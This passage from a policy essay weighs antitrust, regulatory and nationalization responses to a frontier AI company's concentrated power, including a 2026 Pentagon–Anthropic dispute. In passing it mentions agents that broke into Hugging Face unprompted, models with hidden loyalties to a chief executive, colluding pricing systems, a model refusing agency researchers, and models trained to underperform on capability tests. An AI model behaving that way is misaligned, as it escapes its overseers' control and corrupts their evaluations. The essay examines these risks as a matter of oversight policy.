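The first few competitors probably matter most. A second company at the frontier gives a government an alternative supplier and a way to check the first company's claims. A ninth company adds much less to either benefit but still increases the pressure to release quickly. A sensible policy might therefore aim for three or four closely matched companies that must all pass the same safety tests.

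An antitrust judge couldn't choose that policy. Under *Professional Engineers*, she couldn't let Version B keep an illegal monopoly on the ground that competition would make AI development less careful. But she could consider public safety in writing the order. She could require anyone who received Version B's weights to protect them against theft, and she could let the armed forces have the weights before commercial rivals did. In the Google case, the experts were still advising the judge on how to share search results more than nine months after the remedies took effect, even though search results are much less dangerous than a frontier model's weights.

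## What would a law aimed at this kind of power look like?

Judges have to work with existing statutes, but Congress could pass a new one that covered Version A. Congress would have to choose what condition brings a company under the law, who decides whether a company meets it, and what that person may then order. The last choice is awkward because an official with enough authority to control Version A might gain the power that made it dangerous.

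### No-fault monopoly bills

The best known American no-fault proposal is the Industrial Reorganization Act, which Senator Philip Hart, a Michigan Democrat, introduced in 1972 and again in 1973. It would have made monopoly power illegal in itself, however a company had gained it. A court would have presumed monopoly power if any of these things was true:

- The company had earned more than 15% a year on its net worth, after tax, for five years in a row out of the last seven.
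- At least two companies in the market had not competed substantially on price for three years in a row out of the last five.
- Four or fewer companies had made at least half of the market's sales in any of the last three years.

A new commission would have studied seven industries, including cars, steel and computers, and brought cases before a special court that could break companies up. A company could have defended itself by showing that its power came entirely from valid patents, or that a breakup would lose substantial economies of scale. The bill never got out of committee.

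Hart's third condition would probably cover Version A, because it has 30% of sales and its three largest rivals would need only another 20% between them to bring the total to 50%. But the presumption would apply equally to those rivals, and it would still apply to Version A if it had no in-house model. Like the British and German no-fault powers, the bill was aimed at problems in a market. If Version A stopped selling AI and relied on investors' money, it would have no market share and the law wouldn't apply, even though its model would be just as dangerous.

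Other no-fault proposals set stricter conditions. In 1968 a task force appointed by President Lyndon Johnson proposed, over Bork's dissent, breaking up industries in which four or fewer companies had made 70% of sales in at least seven of the past ten years. Requiring a long record protects companies whose lead would soon have disappeared anyway, but the AI market is too young to have such a record, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only in late 2022.

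Hart's bill does fairly well against the objection that such laws move power to the government. The commission would have needed a court order, and the successor companies would have kept the model after a breakup. But the commission could have threatened a great many large companies, and the president could probably fire the members of such a commission at will since *Trump v. Slaughter*.

### Rules for each layer of the industry

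In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) prefer rules that apply before anyone has done harm. They divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models, and the applications built on models. A rule would cover a company because of the layer it works in, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove monopoly power or bad conduct. Most of the rules come from the law of railways, telephones and electricity.

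The simplest such law is separation, which bars a company in one layer of the AI industry from doing business in another. In 1906 Congress stopped railways from carrying most goods from companies they part-owned, so a railway with a stake in a coal mine couldn't favour it over other mines. Narechania and Sitaraman would most like to separate cloud computing from the layers above it. Google would have to split, because it both sells cloud computing and builds AI models. Version B might not have to, since it rents its computing power from other companies.

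Equal access would affect Version B much more. A cloud provider would have to accept every customer on the same published terms, so a data-centre operator that refused Version B's rivals would break the rule, whatever Version B's market share. Narechania and Sitaraman consider equal access second-best to separation, because a regulator can check who owns a business more easily than whether it quietly favours some customers.

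They also propose interoperability rules, like those that let people keep their phone number when they change provider. If AI models shared a software interface, the armed forces in Version C could switch to another model without rewriting everything they had built on the first. This would make them less dependent on the company, provided another company had a good enough model. Procurement rules could help keep such a company in business. A draft White House memorandum that Narechania and Sitaraman cite told agencies to promote competition when they buy AI and to avoid entrenching incumbents.

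The remaining tools are public and cooperative ownership. A public option, such as a state-run supercomputer that researchers and small companies can rent, is a government service that competes with private ones. A cooperative belongs to its users, so universities and nonprofits could own a cloud service together. Either would make computing power easier to get but would not by itself give the state a frontier model.

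Narechania and Sitaraman argue against waiting, because by the time regulators know enough about a technology to control it, the companies that sell it are strong enough to resist. This is a good argument for acting on AI leads while they are small. But most of the toolkit still doesn't cover Version A. Equal access could apply to models as well as cloud services, but it governs how a company treats its customers, and the in-house model has no customers.

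The toolkit mostly moves power to rivals and customers. The main exceptions are the public option, which gives the state its own computing power, and price regulation, which gives officials something to bargain with.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Goldstein and Salib reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (*Minnesota Law Review*, 2026) that the market for AI models doesn't need these rules. In a natural monopoly, one company can supply everybody for less than it would cost two companies to split the market. AI looks like a candidate because training a model is expensive and answering a question is cheap.

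Goldstein and Salib answer that training is cheap compared with the size of the market. Their rough figures are $1 billion to train a leading model, $5 billion to answer all its users' requests, and over $10 billion in revenue. One company serving everybody would spend $6 billion. Two companies that split the users evenly would each spend $1 billion on training and $2.5 billion on answers, or $7 billion together. One company is still cheaper, so the textbook definition strictly fits, but a second company adds only a sixth to the total cost, and revenue would easily cover it. Their title is a little too strong, but they are right that training costs needn't keep competitors out.

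Followers also pay much less than leaders. Goldstein and Salib cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, later reported training a better model for just over $5 million, although critics say this leaves out the cost of the research behind it.

User data also matters less than it used to. Companies now improve models largely by having them attempt problems with checkable answers, so having more users doesn't automatically improve a model the way it improves a social network.

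Goldstein and Salib would do nothing about market power for now. They think a government that set prices and quality standards would have to guess which research would succeed, and that nobody can do this well. A state-run competitor would have to bid for engineers against companies like Meta, which reportedly offered pay packages of $100 million. A cooperative would have no profits to share, because the leading companies spend everything on research.

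These objections are stronger against price regulation than against the other tools. Goldstein and Salib describe utility regulation as a managed monopoly, but separation and equal access are meant to increase competition. They also leave out chips and cloud computing, which they agree look more concentrated. Equal access to computing power is the tool that would do the most about Version B, and they haven't answered the case for it.

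Goldstein and Salib's evidence about followers also offers little reassurance about Version A, because a ministry under attack can't wait six months, as a customer can, for a cheaper model that is nearly as good. They don't claim otherwise. They think governments should worry about cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that nobody can control, but that antimonopoly rules are the wrong tool for those threats.

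### Regulating what an AI aims at

In *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, Crane (2024) expects AI, robotics and other new technologies to make most of antitrust obsolete within years or decades. He argues that antitrust rests on four assumptions that will all fail.

The first is that competitive markets are the best source of information about what people want. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices reveal this information, which no central planner could have. Crane thinks AI systems may come to predict people's wants better than prices do, and may even shape those wants.

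Antitrust also assumes that competition is the best way to give producers good incentives. Officials can't see a manager's motives, so the law relies on rivals to push her towards serving customers. Crane thinks AI reverses this problem, because a company has to state its system's goal, but the steps the system takes are hard to follow.

The third assumption is that an economy can support many independent competitors. Crane expects economies of scale to leave only a few "megafirms". Goldstein and Salib's evidence counts against this prediction, at least for companies that make AI models.

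Finally, antitrust assumes that courts can identify anticompetitive conduct. Crane imagines an automated ice-cream stand on a beach, whose owner tells it to maximize profit without charging less than its costs. It learns to cut prices sharply whenever another vendor appears, and the other vendors stop coming. Nobody told it to drive them away, and it never sold at a loss, so a court would find no predatory pricing. Two systems could also learn to keep prices high without an agreement between their owners, and section 1 of the Sherman Act would not apply because it covers only agreements.

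One of the three responses Crane considers is for courts to keep enforcing antitrust law, which he expects to survive for a generation or more. Merger control would last longest, because companies have to ask permission before they combine. But a company that can grow without limit doesn't need to buy other companies, so merger law wouldn't stop it.

Governments could also require competition inside a dominant company by making each division's AI act as if it were a separate business. Crane doubts this would work. The systems might learn to collude, and power would stay within the company. In Version A, the chief executive could still order both divisions to attack the same ministry.

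Crane thinks the most likely outcome is a third response, in which a regulator controls the goal that a company gives its AI. The regulator might require the AI to maximize the total gain to everyone involved, then divide that gain between shareholders, workers and customers by a fixed formula. A drug company's system, for example, would look for valuable treatments, develop them, and set prices that shared the benefit with patients. The regulator would approve the goal before a dominant company used the system, then monitor the results. Crane prefers this to traditional utility regulation, which sets prices from costs. An AI company might make thousands of products from the same systems, so nobody could say what each one cost, and a guaranteed profit would give the company little reason to innovate.

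Crane's proposal could reach political power too, although he writes mostly about prices and output. The regulator could forbid any goal that involved coercing a government, and apply the ban to Version A whatever its market share. The proposal's weak point is his claim that an AI's goals are easy to see. Developers choose what to reward during training, but a system can learn to pursue something else. OpenAI hadn't told its agents to break into Hugging Face, for example. A regulator who read only the official goal could also miss a secret instruction to obey the chief executive.

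Crane's proposal would move a great deal of power to the government, since officials would decide whom the most productive systems in the economy served. He replies that somebody has to decide, and that democratic oversight is better than leaving it to a few managers. But he says regulators will need AI as capable as the systems they regulate. They would have to get it from the companies or build their own, in which case the state would have the same capability as Version A.

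### Selling the in-house model and training it to obey the law

Cotra proposes two rules that would apply to AI companies regardless of market share. She would require them to let anyone buy any model they use internally. She would also require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train a model to do otherwise.

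The first rule, aimed at Version A, would require the company to sell its best model once it used that model for research. A ministry could then use the model to find holes in its own network, and rivals could use it to speed up their research. The rule would need some limit on price, or the company could comply while charging more per question than any buyer could afford. Narechania and Sitaraman similarly think equal access needs equal pricing to work.

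The company could also keep most of its computing power for itself. If it had enough chips to run a million copies of the model and sold outsiders the use of ten thousand, everyone would have access to the model, but only the company would have a huge automated workforce. Congress would also have to reserve some computing capacity for outsiders.

Another difficulty is that "anyone" includes attackers. Cotra's rule, at least without an exception, would forbid what Anthropic did when it let selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview to fix software before any public release. Congress could allow a short delay for safety work. But if progress were ten times faster than today, a 30-day delay would give the company a lead equal to about ten months of progress at today's pace. The company would also have to stop customers from designing biological weapons, and those restrictions might make the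 customers' version less useful than the one its own staff used.

The second rule would make the model refuse to help with a cyberattack, because cyberattacks are illegal. It would do less about political influence. *Noerr* protects most lobbying, so the model could lawfully plan a campaign to win over the Senate. The rule also wouldn't stop Version C's threat to the defence minister, which the chief executive could make without the model's help. In hard cases, someone also has to decide what is legal. If the president and a court disagreed about an order, the company would have to have trained the model to follow one of them.

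These two rules protect against both company and state power better than the other proposals do. If the model is sold to every buyer, the government gets the same access as everyone else. A model that obeyed the law would restrain the company and would also refuse an illegal order from an official.

Cotra says a third party would have to check that companies comply. The beginnings of such a system exist. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. On December 3 they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised to announce a process for keeping models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. But each company would choose and pay its own auditor, and the published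 commitments don't require it to sell its in-house models. Auditors would also need a reliable way to detect a hidden loyalty, which nobody has yet.

### What the government can already order

The government can also act on an AI company directly. Its mildest power is in procurement, where it can refuse to buy from a company that won't accept its terms. Refusing would do nothing about Version A's in-house model, and in Version C it would mostly hurt the armed forces.

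The Defense Production Act goes further. It allows voluntary agreements between competitors, and it also lets the president make a company accept defence contracts and fill them before its other orders. Congress has to renew most of these powers periodically. In Version C, the president could order the company to keep supplying the armed forces while a dispute continued. The Act might be less useful against Version A, because Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't normally supply. The president could have the rules changed, but a power to buy things probably doesn't include a power to decide how a company trains its model.

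The government can also use the Act to gather information. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report on the training and testing of very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Nationalization is the most complete answer to Version A. The government took over the railways during the First World War and ran them until 1920. But when President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires fair compensation, so buying out even one leading company would be extremely expensive. Anthropic was worth over $1 trillion when its shares began trading in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

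Congress has passed a law of this kind before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the sole owner of the material for nuclear bombs and put the technology under a civilian commission. The law applied because of what the material could do, regardless of anyone's market share. AI is harder to control in this way because companies already use it for ordinary work and can copy it in seconds.

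Nationalization most obviously fails the test of whether a law only moves power to someone else, since the president would then control Version A's model. Linch, commenting on Cotra's essay, worried that the executive branch would control what leading AI systems are trained to value and which of those systems companies may release. It could do that through partial nationalization, without owning the companies.

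### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute shows how these powers work in practice. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, and the military used its Claude models in classified systems. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) recounts that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026, Anthropic refused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's request to drop these limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the department had threatened to label the company a security risk and to use the Defense Production Act to make it give way. He pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as dangerous and the second as essential.

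On March 3, Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two statutes. This also meant other contractors couldn't use Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged the two decisions in separate courts and got opposite results.

In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. That designation relied on a statute about the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. The other relied on a statute that covers the same risk from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). An appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on September 25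 by two votes to one.

The majority thought the department could reasonably worry that Claude would not cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after deployment. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent.

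On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse thought the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

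In one respect the dispute is a mild version of Version C, because a supplier set conditions on how the armed forces could use its system. That gives the department's argument some weight, since most people wouldn't want a company to decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. But the conditions also limited the government's power to watch its citizens and to kill people without a human decision, so removing them shifted power to the state, as critics of government control fear.

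The armed forces were able to resist because they had other suppliers. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of September 11, the department expected to have moved all its classified AI work to other systems by October, about seven months after the designation. In Version C, there would be no other supplier. If Version A had been in Anthropic's place, it would still have had its in-house model. Anthropic says the exclusion lost it billions of dollars in business, but it still raised $81.3 billion from investors in November.

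National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that, after the ruling, the government might use the statute against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the military wants. OpenAI says its own contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The ruling is also a problem for Cotra's second proposal. A model that obeyed the law might refuse an order it judged illegal, and the defence secretary could call that refusal a supply-chain risk, so Congress would have to protect such refusals explicitly.

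### Choosing the trigger and the decision-maker

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | Does it reach Version A's in-house model? | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hart's bill | Four companies with half of sales | Commission and special court | Only by splitting the company | The successor companies |
| Equal access and separation | Working in a layer of the industry | Regulator | No, unless the company must sell it | Rivals and customers |
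| Crane's control of goals | Dominance, or another condition Congress sets | Regulator | Yes, if officials can verify the goal | Whoever sets the goal |
| Cotra's duty to sell | Using a model in-house | Outside verifier | Yes | Every buyer, including attackers |
| Cotra's duty to obey the law | Training a model | Outside verifier | Yes, for illegal uses | Lawmakers and courts |
| Supply-chain exclusion | A finding of security risk | Defence secretary | No | Defence Department |
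| Defense Production Act | A defence need | President | Doubtful | President |
| Nationalization | An act of Congress | Congress, then the president | Yes | President |

A law for Version A needs a trigger that doesn't depend on sales. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires the largest of them to tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use in-house. Anyone can check whether a model crosses that threshold if the company reports its computing honestly. But Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months. If the computing needed fell at the same rate, an equally capable model would need only an eighth as much after two years. Tests of what a model can do would stay relevant for longer, although a company might train its model to do badly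 on them.

Congress could also keep any one person from making all the decisions. It could write the threshold into the statute, have independent inspectors test in-house models, and require a judge to approve any resulting order. If the inspectors reported to Congress and the courts as well as the president, it would be harder for him to suppress a finding about a company he favoured. The inspectors would have no power to use the models for the government. The law could also bind government agencies that train their own models.

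These checks would take time, and Version A could pull further ahead while a judge considered an order. Congress could let inspectors pause a training run for a few days while they waited for the decision. That power over a company would be dangerous, but much smaller than control of its model.
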